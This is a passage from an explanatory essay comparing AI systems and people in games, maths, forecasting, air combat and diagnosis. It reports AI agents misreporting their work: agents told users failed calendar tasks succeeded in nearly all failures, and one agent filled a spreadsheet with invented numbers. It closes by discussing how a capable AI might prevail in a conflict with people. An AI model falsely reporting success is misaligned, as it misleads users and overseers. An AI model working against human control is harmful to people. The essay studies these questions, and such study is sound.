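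0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.65 points a round

compared with (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or about 0.67, for a player who chooses at random.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did win more often than people against opponents with fixed habits, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. This fits their program, which also records how well each move has worked after every combination of previous moves and could use that record to learn the cycle, though more slowly. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on. Neither people nor any of the models beat the most complex of these opponents much more often than chance.

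Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that predict behaviour well, and don't claim that people or models make decisions this way. The program for humans also describes an average player, and an expert might track opponents more closely. Still, these language models adapted to an opponent's mistakes during the game, and did so faster than most people. This is evidence against assuming that language models ignore who they are playing, as Stockfish does.

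### Guessing what other people will guess

In another classic game, players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as half, wins. If everyone else guesses at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 25. If everyone else reasons that far, the best guess is about 12.5, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) described 16 versions of this game, copied from earlier experiments with people, to five language models and collected 50 answers from each model per version. This table shows the average guesses in two versions where the opponents were undergraduates. The "best guess" row is the students' average multiplied by the fraction.

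| | Half the average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.05 | 36.73 |
| Best guess against the students | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 |

Every model guessed lower than the students, which Alekseenko and colleagues describe as more sophisticated behaviour. But the models never played against people, and a lower guess isn't always better. Llama came closest to equilibrium play, yet in the second game its average guess was further from the best guess than the students' average was. Claude would have done very well in the first game and GPT-4o mini in the second. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, quotes the researchers saying that their results "highlight differences rather than superiority".

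The models' guesses did vary with their opponents. When the target was half the average guess, Gemini guessed 0.12 on average against people who had scored well on a test of careful reasoning, and 16.58 against people who had scored badly.

With only two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, a player who chooses 0 can never lose. The average is the midpoint between the two numbers, and the target lies below it, so the lower number is always closer to the target. Game theorists call this choice weakly dominant, because it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. None of the models' 500 answers to the two-player versions gave this explanation, but this failure doesn't distinguish them from humans, because most people miss it too. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

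Results also vary between models. In *Strategizing with AI*, small versions of Llama guessed about as high as people or higher, while the largest guessed much closer to 0. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that model players reasoned less deeply than people in the same kind of game.

Models can also make errors that theories of human reasoning predict. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes a game in which one player, called Row, can win a large prize by choosing Top, but only if the opponent, Column, chooses Left. When Gemini played Row, it picked Top because it expected Column to choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. When it played Column, it picked Right because it expected Row to go for the prize. Each choice makes sense alone, but they rest on contradictory beliefs about how the players will choose. Economists explain this pattern in people by supposing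 that each player thinks only a step or two ahead.

### How models solve mathematics problems

The research group Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 records of reasoning by o3-mini-high, a model OpenAI released in early 2025. Each record contained everything the model wrote while working on a difficult problem. The mathematicians disagreed about how human the reasoning looked, and their ratings varied between records.

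Mathematicians who read records of the model's work recognized some of their own habits, such as curiosity and trying quick experiments before committing to an approach. The model also drew on far more branches of mathematics than any one person would. But it often guessed a general rule from examples and used it without trying to prove it. One mathematician complained that it relied on a few ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them. About 75% of the records contained invented or misremembered material, and some included repeated statements that the work was finished.

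Skipping the proof makes sense when only the final answer counts, as it did on these problems, but a human mathematician needs a proof to convince colleagues. Epoch AI expected later models to resemble human mathematicians less, because developers can generate endless practice problems and so need fewer human examples.

Newer models are much more accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models also know as many ways to solve a problem as people do. They sorted the solutions people had posted online for 80 problems from American school competitions into 217 strategies. Two solutions counted as the same strategy if they depended on the same decisive idea.

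One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green ones, leaving one cube out. The obvious strategy is to consider each colour for the missing cube and add the results: 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A neater one is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last. Every tower of eight comes from exactly one arrangement of nine, so the answer is

9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260

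Gemini 3.1 Pro found the neat strategy. GPT-5.4 produced a long calculation that subtracted the impossible towers from the total, and the researchers classed this with the obvious strategy.

When asked for a single solution, the four models got 95–100% of the answers right. When asked for several different ones, Gemini produced 184 valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. Together they found 50 that weren't in the human collection. Each additional run added fewer new strategies. On 20 of the problems, the best model found 39 of the 55 human strategies in three runs.

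Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have a narrower range of strategies than people, but their collection of human solutions comes from many contributors. A single person might well think of fewer strategies than any of the models. The comparison does show that a model can give nearly perfect answers while missing many of the methods in the kind of human writing it learned from.

### Does reinforcement learning add methods or select them?

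Training by reward could narrow a model's range if it only strengthens methods the model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current training does exactly this. Researchers test the idea by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

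1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its rate on B to 0. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 64 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%, chance of solving B, for an average of about 86%. The trained model averages about 50% because it is almost certain to solve A but never solves B.

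Yue and colleagues found that reward-based training often narrowed the range of problems that models could solve when given many attempts. The original models could already produce the reasoning found in the trained models' solutions. Models did learn new patterns of reasoning from distillation, which is training on another model's solutions. On this evidence, language models learn their methods mainly by imitation, and reward determines which of those methods they use.

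One reason to expect such a limit is that a model that never produces a correct answer never earns a reward to learn from, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. The formula for Diplodocus has a similar limit, because an action that the human model gives zero probability stays at zero however good it is. But language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on what they can find in a realistic number of attempts.

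*Select and Improve* (2026) supports the selection view with a controlled experiment. Researchers first trained models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards, or either way at random. Each direction suited a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning, the model trained in both directions solved nearly everything on its first attempt, because it had learned which one to use. Models trained in only one direction got better at using it where it worked, but didn't learn the other.

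Results from larger models are more mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after training, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) improved by 2.1 percentage points on single attempts, but its score over 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. A fall of that size would be only one problem in a test of 30. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), the number of problems that a model with a trillion parameters could solve within 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while its success on single attempts kept rising. The researchers describe the early gains as bringing out abilities already latent in the model.

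*KARL* (2026), which trained a model to search for information, makes the strongest claim that training creates new abilities. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the possibility that training only made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. If the original model could solve a problem 3% of the time, it would fail all sixteen attempts about 61% of the time (0.97^16).

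Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new method. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a paper which argues that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Most human inventions also combine familiar parts, so a model that only recombined what it had learned could still surprise people. According to the survey on reward modelling, the current consensus is a middle position in which training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems just within its reach.

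Training can also make a model's methods unlike people's just by selecting among methods people already use. If one person in a hundred solves a certain kind of problem by writing a program, and that method earns the most reward in training, the model may use it almost every time.

### Dropping a method that has stopped working

In November 2026, Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested whether current models abandon a failing method, as Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently general agent to do. The agents had to answer questions about fictional people and places by searching a small set of documents. Some began with a record of ten steps that had led to a dead end, and others with an equally long record of neutral work. Each could then search or open a document up to twelve more times. An agent counted as having switched if at least one search returned mostly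 documents from a more promising line of inquiry.

After the neutral record, eight of the nine models switched every time. The record of failure reduced switching by 63.5 percentage points in Qwen3-Next, 17.4 in GLM-5 and 15.0 in Claude Opus 5, and by 8 or less in the other six. So most of these models usually abandoned a failing approach, but greater ability didn't guarantee it. Claude Opus 5 kept to the failing approach more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

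People sometimes persist with a losing plan partly because they feel responsible for it. Responsibility did not seem to explain the models' persistence, since it made no detectable difference whether the record described the failed work as their own or someone else's. They may just have been continuing the pattern in the record.

A wrong starting assumption can also keep an AI system from finding the evidence against it. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, GPT-5.6 Sol found documents contradicting that answer 41 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. GLM-5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. Claude Opus 5 was hardly affected.

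The problem is worse when failure produces no error message. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six smaller models schedule events, manage task lists and send mail with software that changed between tasks. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field was renamed "guests". The tool's current description listed the new name, but an agent that had used the old name before used it again. The calendar accepted the request and saved an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that nothing was wrong.

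When the instructions fully explained the software, agents without earlier experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks. Agents with experience of the old version succeeded in only 26–49%, and reported success in 347 of their 348 failures. They rarely looked anything up before acting. Having agents check the saved result afterwards worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

Xu and colleagues compare this with a well-known human habit. People who have solved several problems one way, even chess experts, often keep using that method when a simpler one is available. The resemblance may be superficial, and the researchers don't claim that the causes are the same.

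Psychologists measure this kind of flexibility with a card-sorting test in which the player must work out a rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule then changes without warning. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most of the models found the first rule faster than people did. But their errors came mainly from applying an old rule after it had changed, whereas people's errors were more often random. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that all the models it tested did much worse than people, while *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) found human-level flexibility in models that can process images. All three papers tested older models, and their disagreement suggests the result depends heavily on the model and on how researchers present the cards.

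Training a model directly on human choices doesn't reliably make it choose as humans do. Researchers trained a model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had it choose repeatedly between two options, one that paid off 80% of the time and one that paid off 20% of the time, and swapped the odds after 50 rounds. Centaur changed its preference only weakly, and in some runs not at all. People usually repeat their last choice, so a model can predict most of their choices without learning how they adapt.

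Agents can also make the opposite mistake and give up too early. According to *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, language models give up an idea after one negative result, when an experienced scientist would first suspect a fault in the experiment. How long to persist depends on the task, so an agent that learned when to stop on one kind of task may stop too early or too late on another.

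### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer a general account of such mixed results. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and call an intelligence strange to the extent that it differs from ours. An AI can be outwardly familiar, acting as people do, but inwardly strange, working by different mechanisms. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few people would make.

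They also reject the idea of a single scale running from less to more intelligent, because any such scale depends on how the tasks are weighted, and nothing about the systems determines the right weights. Suppose one system scores 9 for proving theorems and 3 for reading photographed bills, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the second system's average is higher, at 6.5 to 6. If theorems count double, the first system's average is higher, at 7 to 6.

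This affects how to interpret failures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program mistakes it for something else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute critics' claim that such mistakes prove the programs understand nothing. They cite evidence that the programs respond consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see, and they point out that optical illusions don't prove that people lack intelligence. By the same reasoning, KataGo's failure to protect a ring of stones doesn't show that it is bad at Go. A system that does well on one kind of test may also still do badly at other things.

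Language models fit this account less easily than image-recognition programs do, because they learn from human writing and often act in familiar ways. In the office tasks, agents and people followed nearly the same list of steps, but they didn't always carry out those steps in the same way. One agent with a sensible-looking plan filled in a spreadsheet with invented numbers.

Someone who trusts ratings could accept all of this and still argue, like Tessa in Yudkowsky's story, that a single number predicts most results well enough. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that such a number loses less information when different abilities are more strongly correlated. Their evidence for weak correlations comes mostly from animals and theories of human intelligence, not from measurements of AI systems. If a model that is better at mathematics is nearly always better at negotiation and planning too,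 its overall strength will predict a good deal about contests it has never entered, even if its methods are strange.

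## Predicting contests between people and AI outside board games

People and AI systems have tried the same tasks in air combat, forecasting and medicine, so a forecaster can check whether overall strength predicts results outside board games. Each of the three views suggests something to find out before a contest. Someone who trusts strength will look up past results, someone who counts resources will ask what each side has, including time, and someone who thinks training decides will ask what each side has practised. Together these give a forecaster six questions:

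1. Against whom, and under what conditions, did anyone measure each side's strength?
2. Did training cover this starting position?
3. Does the agent have a model of this opponent?
4. Who has had time to study whom?
5. How fast must each side act?
6. Can either side change its method midway?

The answers help decide how far to trust a past record. Let m be the probability that the coming contest resembles those in an AI's record, r its win rate in such contests, and u its win rate in contests unlike them. Its chance of winning is then

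m × r + (1 − m) × u

Suppose an AI has won 95% of its contests, and a forecaster is 80% sure that the next one is similar. The possibility of a similar contest contributes 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to the AI's chance of winning. The forecaster can't tell from the record how likely the AI is to win if the contest is different, so its overall chance could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. If the forecaster is only 20% sure, the range widens to between 19% and 99%, and the record is almost no help.

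### A simulated dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. A program from Heron Systems beat the other entrants' programs and then won all five fights against an Air Force F-16 instructor (Breaking Defense, 2020). A program with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), so the score alone doesn't show how large the program's advantage was.

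According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's program dominated the other programs by turning straight towards its opponent, firing as it approached, and veering away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training are normally not allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly.

Banger thought these training rules had put him at a disadvantage. They don't apply in real combat, but he told Aviation Week that following them in training builds habits. He might be uncomfortable flying so close or taking a shot from nearly head-on, and "the AI would exploit that". But Javorsek of DARPA said both aircraft had routinely broken the training limits during the fights, so Banger did not always keep to the rules despite his habits.

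The program had also practised far more. *AI Versus Ace* puts its training at 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. These figures are inconsistent, because each fight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The larger number may count simulation steps instead of whole fights. Even so, 12 years of continuous fighting is far more than any pilot gets.

Only the pilot could change his method midway, because the rules barred the programs from learning during the event. After four defeats, Banger said that the "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" and that he would try something different, according to Verdict. In the fifth fight he took the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude. Heron's program had broken that limit in almost half of its defensive situations in earlier trials, and Bell, of Heron, thought Banger was trying to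 exploit this. Heron had already trained the program to stay above the limit.

Someone counting aircraft would have predicted an even match, since both sides flew the same type. Banger's record as an instructor favoured him, but he had earned it in real aircraft and mostly under training rules. The program's wins over other programs showed that it was the best of them, but not how any of them compared with a person. Someone who believed that training decides the winner would have predicted the result most clearly, because the program had practised exactly this contest, while the pilot had practised a safer one.

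Speed and aim probably mattered too, and they would have helped the program whatever method it used. *AI Versus Ace* lists faster reactions among its advantages. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that Bell, when asked about the program's very accurate targeting, stressed that the way the organizers ran the contest put the pilot at a disadvantage. The contest was a one-on-one fight with forward guns, in the style of the Second World War. Modern air combat relies heavily on missiles and on other aircraft, so the result is weak evidence of who would win there.

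In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16, the X-62A, against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA announced the tests in April 2024 and reported that the safety pilots on board had never needed to take over. The flights showed that AI could control a real fighter at close quarters, but DARPA didn't publish who won.

### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which entrants estimate the probabilities of future events. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). On 20 August, AI systems had held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

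Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In this table from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a negative score means the bots were less accurate than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
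| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The professionals still did better individually, with four of the ten ahead of every bot.

The date of a measurement can matter as much as the opponents. In mid-2025, a forecaster with only the first four results would have expected the professionals to keep winning easily, and Metaculus saw no clear trend. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He still thinks this was probably true then, but a year later he considered the two close.

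A prediction also depends on which people the AI is up against. *AI Forecasting in 2026* follows a bot that combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search and came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 people had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, and among them 33rd place is below the middle. The top 3% figure would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the bot could beat a committed forecaster.

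A tie may also come from the limits of the task. Suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the available information is that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If the score is the squared error, this ideal forecast has an expected error of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, the lowest possible, and one who says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.22. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether there is a limit of this kind that neither people nor AI can pass. If both are near it, a much smarter AI would gain little at forecasting but might still gain a great deal at other tasks.

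The strength view predicts these results well if the record is recent, since the near-tie in spring was followed by another in summer. Picking the side with more forecasters would have been a mistake, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against ten people. The training view would have helped little in picking a winner, because forecasters in these tournaments can't interfere with one another and so gain nothing by knowing an opponent's habits.

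But an AI's habits could matter in a contest where the opponent reacts. Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of people with excellent records, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves. It describes a case where its human forecasters barely changed their estimates when the Federal Reserve had given no signal, and were right. The company has a financial interest in the comparison, and its claim that professionals lead the bots on Metaculus by a large margin doesn't match the results of the last two seasons. But if the company is right about market prices, an opponent able to move a market could also move the AI's forecasts.

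### Diagnosis from written cases

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

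*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the test runs. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case record gives only the findings requested. If someone orders a test that isn't in the record, the model invents a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong choice. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of at least 4 counts as correct.

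MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles, as if a panel were discussing the patient. One role keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests of little value. The panel format explains little of the AI's win over individual doctors. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6% of cases, and the panel built on o3 was right in 79.9%. The panel mainly helped by cutting the cost of tests and visits from $7,850 to $2,397 a case. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement in the 2026 study also came from stronger underlying models.

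The physicians did not work under their usual conditions. They were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). They also had no patient in front of them. Without reference materials they were right only 22% of the time, and access to textbooks and the internet raised that by 14 points.

A team might gain far more. If five physicians each had an independent 36% chance of finding the right diagnosis, at least one would find it in 1 − 0.64^5, or about 89%, of cases. This is an upper estimate, because doctors often miss the same cases and the team would also have to recognize which suggestion was right. Even so, the AI's wide margin over one generalist doesn't establish that it would beat a hospital.

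The AI's lead seems to shrink as the test gets closer to ordinary practice. It was 61 points over generalists without references, 47 over those with them, and 33 on emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study of emergency patients, in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, a lead of 12 points. The studies differ in their models, patients and scoring, so the last gap isn't directly comparable with the others. The OpenAI model also received only text, while doctors at work pay attention to images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes.

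Anyone who relied on language models' high scores in medical licensing exams would have correctly picked the models to beat the doctors. Nori and colleagues had warned that such exams could overstate the models' competence because they present all the facts at once, but the models also did well when they had to ask for the facts. The training view correctly suggests that doctors will do worse without the colleagues and patients they are used to working with, but a forecaster couldn't have used it to predict that they would lose on emergency cases too. A forecaster who counted resources would have expected references to help the doctors, and they did, but not enough to change the winner.

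All these figures measure agreement with a recorded diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, where it may be more useful to compare doctors who use the AI with doctors who don't.

### The same model with a different memory

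Changing an AI's test setup can alter its score as much as replacing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting a model to the games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

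| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the two later models are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 beats the other three with 81.2%. A forecaster who saw only those results would name it the strongest player, but the other three all score far above 81.2% when they can keep their reasoning.

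Memory also reduced the reasoning effort needed for a high score. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium up. Without the adapter, the model had apparently spent much of its extra reasoning rediscovering what it had already worked out.

The software adapter around the model contains no solutions to the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, much as a person remembers what happened a few moves ago. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the software for the score. The standard setup can be seen as a handicap that the adapter removes.

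A single measure of strength could not have predicted the difference, because the same model produced both scores. The training view can't explain it either, since the model's training was the same both times. Counting resources works best if memory is included as a resource, but nobody could have calculated the 30-point gain from that alone. Similarly, Leela went from losing to winning at queen odds after a change to the search program around its network.

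How an AI is set up doesn't always matter this much. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that when Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but searched for information in different ways, they scored so closely that chance could explain the differences. But Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that the software around a model makes a much larger difference when everyone uses the most advanced models. A forecaster should therefore ask how an opponent would set up its AI. That setup may be better than any that outsiders have tested.

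### When nobody can rehearse

In all these contests, the organizers fixed the goal, the permitted actions and the scoring. Nobody could cut the power to the other side's computers, recruit allies or refuse to play. Heron could practise in the same simulator that DARPA used for the final, and Metaculus could repeat its comparison until a trend appeared. A conflict between people and a very capable AI would happen at most a few times, from a starting position that nobody can describe now. In the formula for the AI's chance of winning, m would be close to 0, so the result would depend almost entirely on u, the AI's win rate in unfamiliar contests.

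On the pessimistic reading, u would be high for a sufficiently capable AI. Removing the rules would give the more capable side more options, and people may be sure they will lose but unable to say how. Results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are designed to be unfamiliar, offer some support. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and it turned what it saw into compact logical rules for planning its moves. Unfamiliarity alone may therefore give people little protection.

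People's usual methods may also work badly in a conflict with an AI. Pilots keep 500 feet apart for good reasons, but an opponent that doesn't share those reasons could exploit the habit. The people who found KataGo's weakness needed unlimited practice against a frozen copy of it, which they wouldn't have against an AI that was hiding or changing. But an AI trained on human writing would have learned about people in detail before the conflict began.

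Sceptics reply that the successes come from the kind of task that AI systems are easiest to train on. The psychologist Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where answers can be checked. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the player, but they follow consistent rules and each has a solution that people have found. A conflict might offer no clear signal of success until it was over. Metaculus's questions for spring 2026 also all concerned events that would be settled within about five months, and Barak and Edelman argue that better information processing helps less over long periods.

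The tests also left out much of what people would bring to a real conflict, such as a wingman for Banger and colleagues for the physicians. People could change the rules too, for instance by disconnecting systems they no longer trusted. This argument is strongest if people notice the danger in time and still control the machines, but neither is certain.

The two readings differ on how quickly an AI's performance falls as tasks become less like those it has mastered. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks the same question about forecasting, where AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. He considers it unresolved whether they do as well on other kinds, including conditional questions such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Planning depends on such questions because a planner has to compare what would follow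 from each possible action.

Conditional forecasts are slow to test because most conditions are never met. If each condition has a 10% chance, only about ten of a hundred questions can be scored. Those ten would not show how well an AI forecasts against an opponent trying to make its predictions fail.
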